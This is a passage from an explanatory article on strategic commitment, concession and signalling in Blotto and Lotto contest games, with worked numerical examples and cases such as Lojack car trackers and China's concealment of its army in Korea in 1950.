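| 0.5 | Leader commits | 0.364 and 0.136 | 0.441 and 0.559 | 2.458 | 1.079 |
| 2 | Simultaneous | 1.333 and 0.667 | 0.167 and 0.833 | 4.889 | 0.611 |
| 2 | Leader commits | 1.457 and 0.543 | 0.153 and 0.847 | 4.915 | 0.657 |

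The weak leader gains by moving force from the north, which it values more, to the south, which the follower values more. The follower then moves much of its own force south to defend against the threat. The leader's share of the north rises from 42% to 45%, even though it commits less force there. The leader's payoff rises by 14% and the follower's falls by 12%.

As in quantity competition, this works only if the leader can't change its mind afterwards.

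The strong leader does the opposite, adding force in the north and leaving more of the south to the follower. Both gain because each gets a larger share of the region it prefers, but the leader gains only 0.5%, while the follower gains 7.5%.

The reversal follows from the formula for the best commitment in the full version of Liu and colleagues' article. As long as the follower competes in both regions, the leader's best division is 73% in the north and 27% in the south, whatever the budgets. The equilibrium division in simultaneous play changes with the budgets. A weak leader puts only 5% of its force in the south, so committing means sending more there, which leaves the follower worse off. A strong leader puts 33% there, so committing means sending less. The two divisions coincide when the leader has about 1.69 times the follower's budget, and committing then gives the leader no advantage.

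A still stronger leader can drive the follower out of the north altogether. With 3 units, it does best to put 2 in the north and 1 in the south. The follower then sends its single unit south, and the two sides share that region equally. The leader gets 5.5 instead of about 5.30, and the follower gets 0.5 instead of about 0.43. Liu and colleagues proved that a leader keeping the follower out of a battlefield should spend just enough to make competing there unattractive, as the announcer does under the match-or-withdraw rule.

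### How much a leader can gain

Committing can multiply the leader's equilibrium payoff by at most

(leader's budget + follower's budget) / leader's budget.

The proof uses the fact that, in simultaneous play, the leader could always divide its budget in the same proportions as the follower. With a third of the total force, for example, it would get a third of every prize. Its equilibrium payoff is at least that good, and it cannot get more than the full value of all the prizes by committing first. The leader with 0.5 units against 1 can therefore at most triple its payoff, and the leader with 2 units can increase its payoff by at most half. They actually gain only 14% and 0.5%.

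The limit grows without bound as the leader's budget shrinks, and Liu and colleagues showed that the gain itself can too. Suppose the leader has 0.01 units and the follower has 1. The leader values both regions at 1, while the follower values the north at 0.0001 and the south at 1. When both sides move simultaneously, the leader sends nearly everything north. The follower hardly needs to defend the south, so it sends almost half its force north, though it barely values that region. The leader gets about 0.020.

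If the leader instead commits half of its tiny budget to each region, the follower has a reason to concentrate on the south and leaves only about 0.005 units in the north. The leader now gets half the value of the north, and its total payoff rises to 0.505, about 25 times its equilibrium payoff. This multiple keeps growing if the leader's budget shrinks further and the follower's value for the north shrinks in proportion to the square of that budget.

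The follower's behaviour in simultaneous play resembles the worst equilibrium for the brewer with 0.8 units. In both cases, an opponent with spare resources contests a prize it hardly wants because it has no better use for them. A commitment helps by making those resources useful elsewhere. If the opponent could save them or spend them outside the contest, it might leave that prize alone even without an announcement.

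### What survives the change of rules

Under both sets of rules, a weaker player can gain from a public commitment if the two sides rank the prizes differently, and can't if they value them alike. The lottery model is the stronger evidence for this, because the follower keeps all its options. It also shows that the gain need not come from avoiding a bad equilibrium, since both of the games in the table have only one. (Lottery games can have several equilibria too, as Kim and colleagues showed in 2018.)

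Where a weaker announcer should commit depends on how the prizes are awarded. If the larger force takes everything, the announcer should commit only to the prize it values most. In the lottery game, the leader with 0.5 units should move force towards the prize its opponent prefers. A small force has no effect on a winner-take-all contest if the opponent can beat it with little force of its own, but in a lottery it takes a share of the prize and so gives the opponent a reason to respond.

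The best commitment is often easier to calculate than the result of staying silent. In the lottery game, the leader can rank the battlefields by how much more it values them than the follower does. Liu and colleagues proved that if the follower abandons any battlefields under the best commitment, they are the ones ranked highest, so with ten battlefields the leader has to check only 10 cases instead of 1,023. Nobody has found a general formula for the equilibria of the simultaneous game, in which the leader stays silent.

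With more than two players, even an approximate equilibrium can be hard to compute. Bichler and Ghosh studied winner-take-all Blotto games with many players, each with its own values for the prizes. They proved that finding a close approximation to an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give a fast way to find Nash equilibria in all ordinary two-player games, and nobody knows of one. This holds even if each player has only three indivisible units. The problem is easy with one unit each, and nobody knows whether it is hard with two. A firm with several rivals may therefore be unable to compute the equilibrium it should compare an announcement with.

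An announcer also has to know what the prizes are worth to its opponent, and how much it loses by being wrong depends heavily on the rules. Suppose the brewer with 0.8 units commits 0.314 of them to the north because it believes the opponent values the region at 0.1, when the true value is 0.2. The opponent matches, as it would match any commitment the announcer could make there, and the announcer gets 0.035 instead of 0.924. A mistake does less harm in the lottery game. If the leader with 0.5 units believes that the follower values the north at 0.5, when it really values it at 1, the mistaken commitment still brings the leader about 2.19, slightly more than the 2.10 it would get in simultaneous play.

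## Turning an opponent towards someone else

A weaker player can't gain from a public commitment against a single opponent who values the prizes the same way, but it can if the opponent has someone else to fight. Chandan and colleagues give the example of two companies protecting their data servers from the same hacker. Neither company is responsible for the other's security, and they don't coordinate. If one publicly commits security resources to some of its servers, the hacker may put more effort into attacking the other company.

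### One opponent on two fronts

In their three-player model, the announcer and another defender each compete with the opponent on a separate front, which is a group of battlefields. The announcer may first commit force to one battlefield on its own front. The opponent matches the force or withdraws, and divides the rest of its budget between the fronts. All three players see this division, and the opponent then plays an ordinary Lotto game on each front.

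The model takes the opponent's best division of its force from *Coalitional Colonel Blotto Games with application to the economics of alliances* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2008). Suppose the opponent has 1 unit of force, the announcer 0.7 and the other defender 0.6, and that the announcer's front is worth 1.5 and the other defender's 1. Until the opponent matches the defender's force on a front, each unit it sends there wins the front's value divided by twice the defender's force, which is 1.07 on the announcer's front and 0.83 on the other. Beyond that point, each extra unit wins less than the one before.

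The opponent therefore starts with the announcer's front. It adds force there up to 0.794 units, the point at which an extra unit wins only 0.83, and sends the remaining 0.206 to the other front. The announcer expects to win 0.66 of its 1.5, and the other defender expects to win 0.83 of its 1.

At first, the announcer faces most of the attack because its front offers more value for each unit of defending force. Suppose one of its battlefields is worth 0.5, and it publicly commits just under 0.1 units there. The opponent matches this and wins the battlefield. The announcer now has slightly more than 0.6 units to defend battlefields worth a total of 1, while the other defender has exactly 0.6 units to defend the same value. This makes attacking the other defender slightly more profitable, so the opponent sends 0.6 units there and only 0.3 to the rest of the announcer's front.

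| What the announcer does | Opponent's force, announcer's front and other front | Announcer's payoff | Other defender's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 0.794 and 0.206 | 0.661 | 0.828 | 1.010 |
| Commits just under 0.1 to a prize of 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 1.250 |
| Commits almost nothing to a prize of 0.5 | 0.352 and 0.648 | 0.749 | 0.463 | 1.288 |
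| Gives up a prize of 0.34 | 0.398 and 0.602 | 0.830 | 0.499 | 1.171 |

The announcer and the opponent both gain from the commitment, at the other defender's expense. (If a lost prize counts as a negative score, as it does in the 2020 article, the announcer's payoff rises from about −0.18 to 0, the opponent's rises from −0.48 to 0, and the other defender's falls from 0.66 to 0.)

### The three-player theorem

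Let A be the announcer's budget and D the other defender's, both smaller than the opponent's budget of 1. Let V be the value of the announcer's front, W the value of the other front, and v the value of the prize that the announcer commits force to. Theorem 3 of Chandan and colleagues concerns a commitment of

t = A − D(V − v)/W,

which leaves both fronts with the same value per unit of defending force. The announcer should commit very slightly less than this, so that the other front is the better target. The theorem gives conditions that are enough for the commitment to help:

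- The amount t is positive. The opponent favours the announcer's front before the commitment and the other front after it, when it sends the announcer's remaining battlefields less force than the announcer has there.
- The prize is worth at least tW/(2D), which is what the opponent could win by using the same force on the other front. This ensures that the opponent matches the commitment.
- The lighter attack makes up for the lost prize. If the opponent would otherwise have attacked both fronts, this requires W(A + D − 1) to be at least √(VWAD) − (V − v)D. A similar inequality covers an opponent who would have sent everything to the announcer's front.

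In the example, the prize is worth 0.5 and the force needed to match would win only 0.083 elsewhere. The two sides of the last inequality are 0.3 and 0.194.

The amount committed matters a great deal. If the announcer commits 0.11 units instead of just under 0.1, its remaining front is again the better target. The opponent takes the prize and still attacks the announcer more heavily, and the announcer's payoff falls to about 0.50.

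With these budgets, the announcer's payoff after the commitment is 1 − v/2. The announcer gains by using any prize worth between 1/3 and about 0.68, and gains most when the prize is worth only slightly more than 1/3. A prize worth less than 1/3 is too small to turn the opponent away.

### Giving up a prize

The force committed to the prize contributes almost nothing to the gain. If the announcer commits a negligible amount to the prize of 0.5, the opponent takes it with almost no force, but the announcer still gets 0.749, compared with 0.750 after the larger commitment. In both cases the announcer has about twice the opponent's force on the rest of its front, with 0.7 units against 0.352 after the negligible commitment and 0.6 against 0.3 after the larger one.

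The announcer could therefore give the prize away. Chandan, Paarporn and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Art of Concession in General Lotto Games* that giving up a prize can help a defender that shares an opponent with someone else, but publicly discarding part of its budget never can. With fewer resources and the same prizes to defend, the defender becomes a more attractive target. For example, if the announcer discards 0.1 of its 0.7 units, its payoff drops from 0.661 to 0.612.

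Neither kind of concession helps in a two-player Lotto game. A player who gives up a prize still faces the same opposing budget, so they win the same share of a smaller total.

The most useful concession is just large enough to make the other front the better target for the opponent. In the example, that is a prize worth slightly more than 1/3. Giving up 0.34 raises the announcer's payoff by about a quarter, to 0.830. If the announcer gives up only 0.30, the opponent still concentrates on it, and it ends up with 0.59, less than if it had given up nothing.

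The announcer has to give up the prize irrevocably, because once the opponent has moved most of its force to the other front, the announcer could raise its payoff to 1.07 by competing for the prize after all.

Chandan and colleagues found two limits on when this works. First, the defenders must together have at least as much force as the opponent. Otherwise the opponent can outnumber each defender on its own front, and the concession Chandan and colleagues studied brings no benefit. Second, the two fronts can't differ too much in value per unit of defending force. If the announcer's front were worth 3 instead of 1.5, it would have to give up more than 1.83 to turn the opponent away. It would then get 0.83, compared with 1.05 if it kept everything.

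Within those limits, the gain occurs across a range of budgets and values. Paarporn and Marden describe the cases where a concession helps as a set of positive measure, which means that budgets and values drawn at random would produce such a case with nonzero probability. But choosing the best concession requires knowing the other defender's strength. Suppose the announcer gives up 0.35 because it believes the other defender has 0.6 units, but the other defender actually has 0.62. The opponent stays, and the announcer gets 0.57 instead of the 0.65 it would have got by keeping the prize. Giving up 0.5 is safer, because it works as long as the other defender has less than 0.7 units, but the announcer then gets only about 0.75.

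The other defender may also respond, and both articles leave open what happens when each defender can make such a move. Under the same formulas, after the announcer gives up 0.34, the other defender can turn the opponent back towards the announcer by giving up a prize worth just 0.01. This raises the other defender's payoff from 0.50 to 0.74 and lowers the announcer's to 0.58. Both defenders are then worse off than if neither had conceded anything, and the opponent is better off.

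### Gifts between allies

In Kovenock and Roberson's model, one defender can give part of its force to the other before the opponent divides its budget. This gift can benefit both defenders, even though each cares only about its own front and the recipient gives nothing back.

Suppose the opponent again has 1 unit and both fronts are worth 1, but one ally has 1 unit and the other has 0.1. The opponent sends 0.316 units against the weaker ally, enough to win most of that front, and 0.684 against the stronger. If the stronger ally gives the weaker one 0.15 units, the opponent needs more force to keep winning on the weaker ally's front, so it moves some there from the stronger ally's front.

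| | Before the gift | After the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger ally's force | 1 | 0.85 |
| Opponent's force against it | 0.684 | 0.539 |
| Stronger ally's payoff | 0.658 | 0.683 |
| Weaker ally's force | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Opponent's force against it | 0.316 | 0.461 |
| Weaker ally's payoff | 0.158 | 0.271 |

The stronger ally gives 15% of its force to the weaker one, and the opponent then sends 21% less force against the stronger ally. The weaker ally faces a heavier attack, but it has two and a half times as much force as before to meet it. Unlike with a concession, the opponent loses value and neither defender is worse off.

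When the opponent has more force than the receiver on the receiver's front but not more than the giver on the giver's, Kovenock and Roberson's exact condition for a gift to help both is

G + R > 2√(gR/(rG)),

where G and R are the giver's and receiver's budgets and g and r are the values of their fronts. Here the left side is 1.1 and the right side about 0.63. In the earlier example, with 0.6 and 0.7 units, the other defender would have to be the giver, and the two sides are 1.3 and 1.76, so no gift can benefit both. Chandan and colleagues observe that this is a general pattern. Alliances of this kind form when the defenders' strengths, relative to what they have to defend, are very different, while concessions help when they are close. Shah (2023), in *Battlefield Transfers in Coalitional Blotto Games*, looks for ways to reward both allies more reliably by letting them exchange battlefields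 as well as forces.

The giver benefits only if the opponent sees the gift and can react to it. If the opponent in the example kept 0.684 units on the stronger ally's front, that ally's payoff would fall from 0.658 to 0.598. Kovenock and Roberson argue that opponents will often see such gifts, because allies take time to agree on them and may announce them publicly. A gift is also harder to undo than moving one's own troops, because the receiver would have to cooperate.

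Their historical example is American aid to the Soviet Union under the Lend-Lease Act of 1941, which they put at $9 billion to $11 billion over four years. Some historical accounts suggest that the United States didn't expect repayment. But the United States also had good reason to care whether the Soviet Union survived, a motive deliberately left out of the model, so the example doesn't show that the purpose of the aid was to divert German forces.

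Two related articles differ in whether the opponent sees the allies' transfers before dividing its own resources. In *A Three-Stage Colonel Blotto Game with Applications to Cyber-Physical Security*, by Gupta, Schwartz and colleagues (2014), a hacker watches two server networks share resources and then divides its own. In *A Three-Stage Colonel Blotto Game*, by Gupta, Başar and Schwartz (2014), the opponent divides its forces at the same time as the allies make their transfers. The second article concludes that extra information doesn't necessarily help the player who receives it. According to Chandan and colleagues, both allies do better in this work if they announce their transfers to the opponent.

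An opponent can end up worse off because it can watch, as in the example above. It gets 1.046 after seeing the gift of 0.15 units. If the allies knew it couldn't see the gift, the stronger ally would have no reason to make it, and the opponent would get 1.184. Seeing the gift helps the opponent once it has been made, but the allies' knowing in advance that the opponent will look leaves it worse off overall.

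### Hidden trackers in American cars

Car theft provides evidence on whether visible protection sends attackers elsewhere. A thief who sees that one car is well protected can steal another, whose owner is in the position of the other defender. Protection that thieves can't see may make other cars safer, because thieves have to treat every car as possibly protected.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, tested the second possibility with Lojack, a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. If someone steals the car, the company activates the transmitter and the police can follow its signal. American cars with Lojack carry no sign of it, so installing it doesn't make that particular car less likely to be stolen. Any fall in theft after Lojack's arrival therefore benefits car owners in general.

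Lojack started in Massachusetts in 1986, reached South Florida in 1988 and served 12 markets by the end of 1994, so Ayres and Levitt could study car theft as Lojack spread. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, reports that after Lojack arrived, car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. These are before-and-after figures, so other changes in those cities could explain part of the decline. But Ayres and Levitt also found a smaller fall in the rest of each state, where theft would have risen if thieves had just moved out of the cities.

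Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, notes that in Ayres and Levitt's estimates, putting the hidden Lojack device in only 2% of cars reduces theft by 60%. The drawback of secrecy is that buyers pay for protection that mostly benefits other people, so too few people buy it.

### Advertised trackers in Mexico

Gonzalez-Navarro studied the same device in Mexico, where thieves could tell which cars had it. Ford had an exclusive agreement to install Lojack free in certain new models, but only in participating states. The programme began in Jalisco in 2001 and reached three more states, including the Mexico City area, in 2002. It eventually covered nine models. The transmitter was hidden, but Ford's dealers advertised the programme heavily, so a thief could work out from a new car's model and state that it had one.

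Gonzalez-Navarro used insurance companies' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 and sales figures for each model in each state. He compared theft before and after the Lojack programme began, allowing for existing trends in each state and differences between models. He avoided the common method of comparing states with Lojack to states without it because, if thieves move between states, theft changes in the states without it too, and the comparison gives the wrong answer.

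| Cars | Thefts per year before | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Lojack models in Lojack states | 247 | −119 (−48%) |
| The same models in other states | 42 | +22 (+52%) |
| Other models in Lojack states | 3,873 | −298 (−8%), not statistically significant |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 (+5%), not statistically significant |

About 18% of the thefts prevented in the Lojack states reappeared as thefts of the same models elsewhere. In the one-third of other states closest to the programme, the risk of theft for these models rose by 156%, while the changes farther away were not statistically significant. Gonzalez-Navarro argues that thieves supplying the spare-parts market needed particular models, so they had to find them elsewhere.

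He found no clear evidence that thieves switched to other models, but his estimate is too imprecise to rule it out. The estimate for other models in the Lojack states has a standard error of 236 thefts a year, about twice the number of thefts that the programme prevented. Even if every deterred thief had stolen a different model in the same state, the increase might not have been detectable. The 18% therefore includes only the displacement that he could measure, and the total could be larger.

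If most of the prevented thefts did disappear, the other owners suffered less than the other defender in the Lotto model. In that model, the opponent has a fixed budget and gains nothing from leaving any of it unused, so it moves whatever it withdraws from one front to the other. Thieves, by contrast, can also respond to better protection by stealing fewer cars.

The programme also shows that an announcement needn't identify every protected target. Ford paid for only the first year of the recovery service, and about 60% of owners then renewed it at a cost of around $100 a year. Thieves couldn't see who had renewed. Yet the risk of theft was 44% lower in a car's second year, almost as large a reduction as the 51% in its first. (Some thieves may not have known that the service could lapse.)

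Ford had hoped that the trackers would sell more cars, but the models' market shares did not rise, and Ford ended the programme in 2006 to cut costs. The Mexican company that sold Lojack then began offering it to all drivers in every state, so thieves could no longer tell from a car's model whether it had a tracker.

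## Showing or hiding how strong you are

An announcer that reveals its strength, rather than its plan, helps the opponent decide how much to spend on competing. This may deter the opponent or lead it to buy more resources.

Revealing a capability can also teach the opponent how to defeat it. A firm can replace a leaked plan, but if an opponent learns to jam an army's radar, the army may lose the use of that radar in every later battle.

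### Deterring the opponent or provoking it

Suppose an announcer has either 1.2 or 0.5 units of force in a Lotto game worth 1 in total, and the opponent has to buy its own force at a fixed price per unit. If the opponent knows it faces 1.2 units, then by the Lotto formula it wins at most 1/2.4, or 0.417, for each unit it buys, so it buys nothing if a unit costs 0.5. If it knows it faces 0.5 units, its first purchases win 1 per unit, and at the same price it does best to buy 0.71 units. But if a unit costs only 0.2, the opponent competes in both cases, and it buys more against the stronger announcer (1.73 units instead of 1.12).

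What the opponent believes therefore matters as much as what is true. These payoffs follow from the equations that Paarporn and Brown use:

| Cost per unit | Announcer | Payoff if the opponent thinks it is strong | Payoff if the opponent thinks it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Strong | 0.346 | 0.537 |
| 0.2 | Weak | 0.144 | 0.224 |
| 0.5 | Strong | 1 | 0.849 |
| 0.5 | Weak | 1 | 0.354 |

Strong and weak announcers both want to look weak when force is cheap and strong when it is expensive. In the second case, weak announcers gain more from looking strong. In either case, the opponent has no reason to believe an announcer who merely states its strength.

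### When silence gives the announcer away

When people can prove good news, however, they may have to reveal nearly everything, as the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 articles. Suppose a seller knows its product's quality, a whole number from 1 to 5, and can prove it for free. Buyers think the five levels are equally likely and pay what they expect the product to be worth. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay 3, so sellers with quality 4 or 5 would do better to prove it. Buyers would then expect only 2 from a silent seller, so a seller with quality 3 would disclose too, followed by one with quality 2. This process, which economists call unravelling, leaves only sellers with quality 1 silent, so buyers can infer their quality anyway.

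The same thing happens in the Lotto game when a unit costs 0.5. A strong announcer proves its strength, and the opponent stays out. If the announcer is silent, the opponent takes this as a sign of weakness and buys 0.71 units. When strong and weak announcers are equally likely, the announcer's expected payoff is 0.677, compared with 0.461 if it can't prove its strength.

But the argument relies on several conditions that often fail between rivals. One is that everyone wants to look strong. When a unit costs 0.2, however, a strong announcer prefers to keep quiet, and a weak one would like to prove its weakness. Weakness is hard to prove because a firm can show the money it has, but can't easily show that it has no more elsewhere. If only strength can be proved, both types stay silent and the opponent learns nothing.

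For silence to prove weakness, a strong announcer must also lose little by proving its strength. Suppose a unit costs 0.5 again, but a demonstration would expose a flaw and reduce the strong announcer's payoff by 0.2. Revealing its strength would then leave it with 0.8, less than the 0.849 it gets if the opponent mistakes it for a weak announcer. Strong announcers would therefore sometimes stay silent, and silence would no longer prove weakness. Silence also reveals little if the opponent doesn't know there is anything to disclose, as with a secret weapons programme.

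Unravelling takes several steps of reasoning, which people may not follow to the end. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann tested this in an experiment that varied the cost of disclosure and whether people decided simultaneously or in sequence. People disclosed more when disclosure cost less and when they decided in sequence, and disclosure was almost complete when both conditions held.

### Which type wants to be known

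The direction of unravelling is less obvious when effort improves a player's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee a win. Epstein and Mealem (2013), in *Who Gains from Information Asymmetry?*, studied a contest in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of total effective effort. The opponent's ability is 1, so each unit of its effort counts as one unit. The announcer's ability may be higher or lower, and at first only the announcer knows it.

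Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the announcer is equally likely to have either of two abilities. Here are its expected payoffs for two different pairs:

| Possible abilities | Actual ability | Payoff if the opponent knows it | Payoff if the opponent doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or 4 | 0.5 | 11.1 | 13.2 |
| 0.5 or 4 | 4 | 64.0 | 60.0 |
| 0.25 or 2 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.25 or 2 | 2 | 44.4 | 49.8 |

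In the first pair, the strong announcer wants the opponent to know its ability, and in the second, the weak one does. The opponent spends most against an announcer about as able as itself, because the result is then most in doubt. It spends 22.2 against an announcer with ability 0.5 or 2, but only 16 against one with ability 0.25 or 4. If it doesn't know which announcer it faces, it spends an amount in between. The announcer whose ability is further from the opponent's therefore gains if the opponent knows which one it faces.

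Epstein and Mealem give a simple test for which type of announcer wants its ability known. The stronger type does if the product of the two possible abilities is above 1, and the weaker type does if it is below 1. The probability of each type doesn't matter. An announcer with exactly the opponent's ability always prefers secrecy, because revealing its ability would lead to the hardest fight.

If announcers can only tell the truth or stay silent, the type that wants to be known reveals itself, and the opponent can identify the other type by its silence. This can lower both sides' average payoffs. In the second pair, the announcer's average payoff falls from 26.3 to 24.2 when its ability becomes known, and the opponent's falls from 39.0 to 37.6, because on average the two sides spend more on fighting. A weak announcer still reveals itself because it cares about its own payoff, not the average.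 Ewerhart and Grünseis noted the same possibility in a more general model.

In *Voluntary Disclosure in Asymmetric Contests*, Ewerhart and Lareida study contests in which both sides have secrets. If one side is the favourite whatever the secrets are, full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome. An underdog at its weakest reveals this so that the favourite will ease off, and a favourite at its strongest reveals this to discourage the underdog. The result can fail if the two sides might be similar in strength.

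Ewerhart and Grünseis's conclusion also depends on the rule for winning. They say it is the opposite of the one for contests in which the higher spender always wins, so it shouldn't be applied to Blotto games. It also requires that contestants can prove how strong they are. Epstein and Mealem point out that if an announcer can lie, the type that prefers to hide will claim to be the other type, and the opponent will learn nothing from either type's claim.

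They also found that an announcer that doesn't yet know its own ability would choose secrecy if the product of the possible abilities is below 1, and openness if it is between 1 and 4. Above 4, the choice depends on how far apart the abilities are. An announcer might therefore benefit from setting its disclosure policy before it learns its ability.

### Fixing in advance how often to say "strong"

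Paarporn and Brown's announcer chooses a signalling rule before it learns whether its budget is high or low, and the opponent knows the rule. A strong announcer always says "strong", while a weak one says "strong" with a chosen probability and otherwise says "weak". After hearing the signal, the opponent revises its estimate of the announcer's budget, then buys its own force. The approach comes from work on Bayesian persuasion, in which someone influences a decision by choosing what information the decision-maker will receive.

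The announcer's budget is again either 1.2 or 0.5, with equal odds, and each unit costs the opponent 0.5. The opponent stays out if the announcer's expected budget is at least 1. Without a signal, the expected budget is 0.85, so the opponent buys 0.92 units. If only strong announcers say "strong", the opponent infers a budget of 1.2 and stays out. Since an expected budget of 1 would be enough, a weak announcer can sometimes say "strong" too and still keep the opponent out.

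When the player is weak, it can announce "strong" at most 40% of the time and still keep the opponent out. The opponent then hears "strong" with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.7. The player really is strong in five sevenths of those cases, so its average budget is exactly 1. At that average the opponent is indifferent between entering and staying out, and Paarporn and Brown assume that it stays out.

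| What a weak announcer does | Chance that the opponent stays out | Announcer's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "strong", so the signal means nothing | 0 | 0.461 | 0.078 |
| Never says "strong" | 0.5 | 0.677 | 0.146 |
| Says "strong" 40% of the time | 0.7 | 0.806 | 0.088 |
| Says "strong" 41% of the time | 0 | 0.456 | 0.088 |

The best rule raises the announcer's payoff by 75%. It doesn't hurt the opponent, which at least avoids buying force for contests it would probably lose. But as with the public commitments in earlier examples, going slightly past the best choice sharply lowers the announcer's payoff. One extra false signal in a hundred makes the opponent compete again and leaves the announcer slightly worse off than if it had sent no signal. Saying "strong" only 35% of the time is safer and still gives the announcer a payoff of 0.790.

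### When the signal helps

Let H and L be the high and low budgets, M the average budget before any signal, p the probability of the high budget and c the opponent's cost per unit. If p is at least (H − 2L)/(H − L), which is 0.286 here, signalling helps exactly when

1/(2H) ≤ c < 1/(2M).

A weak announcer should then say "strong" with probability

(p/(1 − p)) × (2cH − 1)/(1 − 2cL).

In the example, signalling helps if a unit costs at least 0.417 but less than 0.588. Below that range, the opponent competes even if it is sure the announcer is strong, and above it, the opponent stays out even without an announcement.

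If strong announcers are rarer, Paarporn and Brown's conditions are more complicated, because the opponent may buy just enough force to fight a weak announcer and give up against a strong one. Signalling can still help by making a weak announcer seem less likely. If only a fifth of announcers are strong and a unit of force costs 0.75, weak announcers say "strong" three quarters of the time under the best rule, which raises the payoff from 0.587 to 0.887.

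Signalling can at most nearly double the announcer's payoff, when the announcer is almost certainly strong and the high budget is only just enough to keep the opponent out. For example, if 95% of announcers are strong and a unit costs 0.42, a little doubt is enough to make the opponent enter, and the announcer's expected payoff without a signal is 0.495. The best signalling rule removes enough of that doubt to raise it to 0.975.

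Paarporn and Brown require strong announcers to always say "strong", arguing that a competitor wouldn't want to seem weaker than it is. But under their own equations, a competitor does want to seem weaker when the unit cost of force is low, such as 0.2. The restriction may not affect the result, since they report that the same rule remained best in their computations without it. An opponent who knows the rule can't be led to underestimate the announcer on average, so wanting to look weak isn't enough to make a signal useful.

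### Can the announcer bind itself to the rule?

The larger difficulty is that a weak announcer has a strong reason to break the rule. When the rule requires it to say "weak", it expects 0.354 if it complies, but it gets everything if it says "strong" and the opponent believes it. An opponent who foresees this will ignore the signal, and the announcer will again expect 0.461.

A firm could use an outside test to commit itself to the best rule for revealing its strength. Suppose a certification body uses a test that every strong firm passes and that 40% of weak firms also pass. The firm would be following the best rule if, before learning its own strength, it agreed to publish the result. This works only if the firm cannot repeat the test, suppress a bad result or choose a more lenient examiner afterwards. A reputation for sticking to the rule might also help if the firm expects many later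 contests, although rivals would need a long record to tell whether it was bluffing 40% or 50% of the time.

A firm that can prove its strength can get part of the gain without committing to a rule in advance. Unravelling gives it 0.677 on average, the same as a fully truthful rule. It needs commitment only to raise that average to 0.806, and this further gain comes from weak announcers passing as strong.

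### Pretending to be weak

States face the same problem when they bargain under threat of war. A war destroys things that both sides value, so they would usually do better to agree on the settlement it would have produced. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that they may fail to agree because each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to misrepresent it. The usual concern is that weak states will pretend to be strong, and Fearon's later work on tying hands and sinking costs examined how a strong state can distinguish itself from a weak one.

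In 1950 China hid its strength from the United Nations forces advancing through North Korea under American command, even though it wanted to stop them. It issued warnings, but it moved its army into Korea secretly over mountain roads and hid its men and equipment by day. In late November the American command estimated that it faced no more than about 70,000 Chinese volunteers, when there were more than 300,000 Chinese soldiers in Korea. Their counterattack defeated the UN offensive launched on 24 November. Thomas Schelling found the secrecy hard to explain, since a visible Chinese army might have persuaded the UN forces to halt.

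Slantchev (2010) argues in *Feigning Weakness* that a strong state wants its opponent to know its strength while they are bargaining, but if bargaining fails, it would rather fight an opponent who has underestimated it. It can't have both, because what the opponent learns in the negotiations affects its preparations for war.

For example, suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. The announcer, equally likely to be strong or weak, demands a share. The opponent can accept or go to war, which costs each side 5. Before fighting, the opponent can also spend 10 on extra preparation, which changes the announcer's chance of winning as follows:

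| Announcer | Opponent unprepared | Opponent prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 60% |
| Weak | 20% | 15% |

Preparation is worth 30 to the opponent against a strong announcer and 5 against a weak one. Preparing is therefore worthwhile only if the opponent thinks the announcer is more than 20% likely to be strong.

In one equilibrium, a weak announcer always demands 39. A strong one demands 75 three quarters of the time and 39 otherwise, just often enough that an opponent who hears the smaller demand thinks there is a 20% chance that the announcer is strong. The opponent rejects a demand for 75 in 88% of cases, and prepares before it fights. It rejects a demand for 39 in 40% of cases and fights unprepared. (Other rejection rates are possible.)

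A strong announcer expects 57.4 from either demand. If the opponent accepts the smaller demand, the announcer gets poor terms, but a war is worth 85 to it against an unprepared opponent, compared with 55 against a prepared one. So a strong announcer that makes the smaller demand to look weak hopes the opponent will refuse.

A strong announcer feigns weakness less often when surprise is worth more. If its chance of beating an unprepared opponent rises from 90% to 95%, it feigns weakness 20% of the time instead of 25%. The opponent has more to lose by being unprepared, so a smaller chance of a feint is enough to make it prepare, and the announcer has to feign weakness less often to avoid prompting that.

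Slantchev concludes that openness could put democracies at a disadvantage, although many political scientists argue that public debate makes a democratic leader's threats more credible. If debate reveals how willing a country is to fight, a strong country can't feign weakness and a weak one can't benefit from the suspicion that it might be strong. In the example, a weak announcer could then get only 25, compared with an average of 29.4 in the equilibrium with feints. Slantchev suggests that the same logic applies to secret defensive alliances, which don't deter an attacker but also give it no reason to look for allies of its own.

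Strong states don't always gain by hiding, however. In a second version of the model, which uses the same kind of contest as Epstein and Mealem's, both sides choose how hard to fight. A strong state in this version always does worse as the opponent becomes more convinced of its strength, but this result assumes that the opponent can fight fairly easily. Specifically, it assumes that the product of the announcer's two possible abilities, measured against the opponent's, is below 1. If the opponent is less capable, the product can be above 1, and a strong state would then prefer the opponent to know its strength.

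The Korean case also allows other explanations. Some historians think China wanted the war, though Slantchev disputes this. If they are right, China gave up no deterrent by hiding its army. Slantchev's own account also includes American air power. If Chinese troops had shown themselves, American planes might have bombed them before they could fight, so revealing the army would have weakened it even if the United States didn't prepare more in response.

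### Weapons that depend on secrecy

Some capabilities lose their value when an opponent learns about them. Brendan Green and Austin Long call these clandestine capabilities. But a secret weapon can't deter anyone. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a device that will destroy the world if the country is attacked, but hasn't yet told the Americans.

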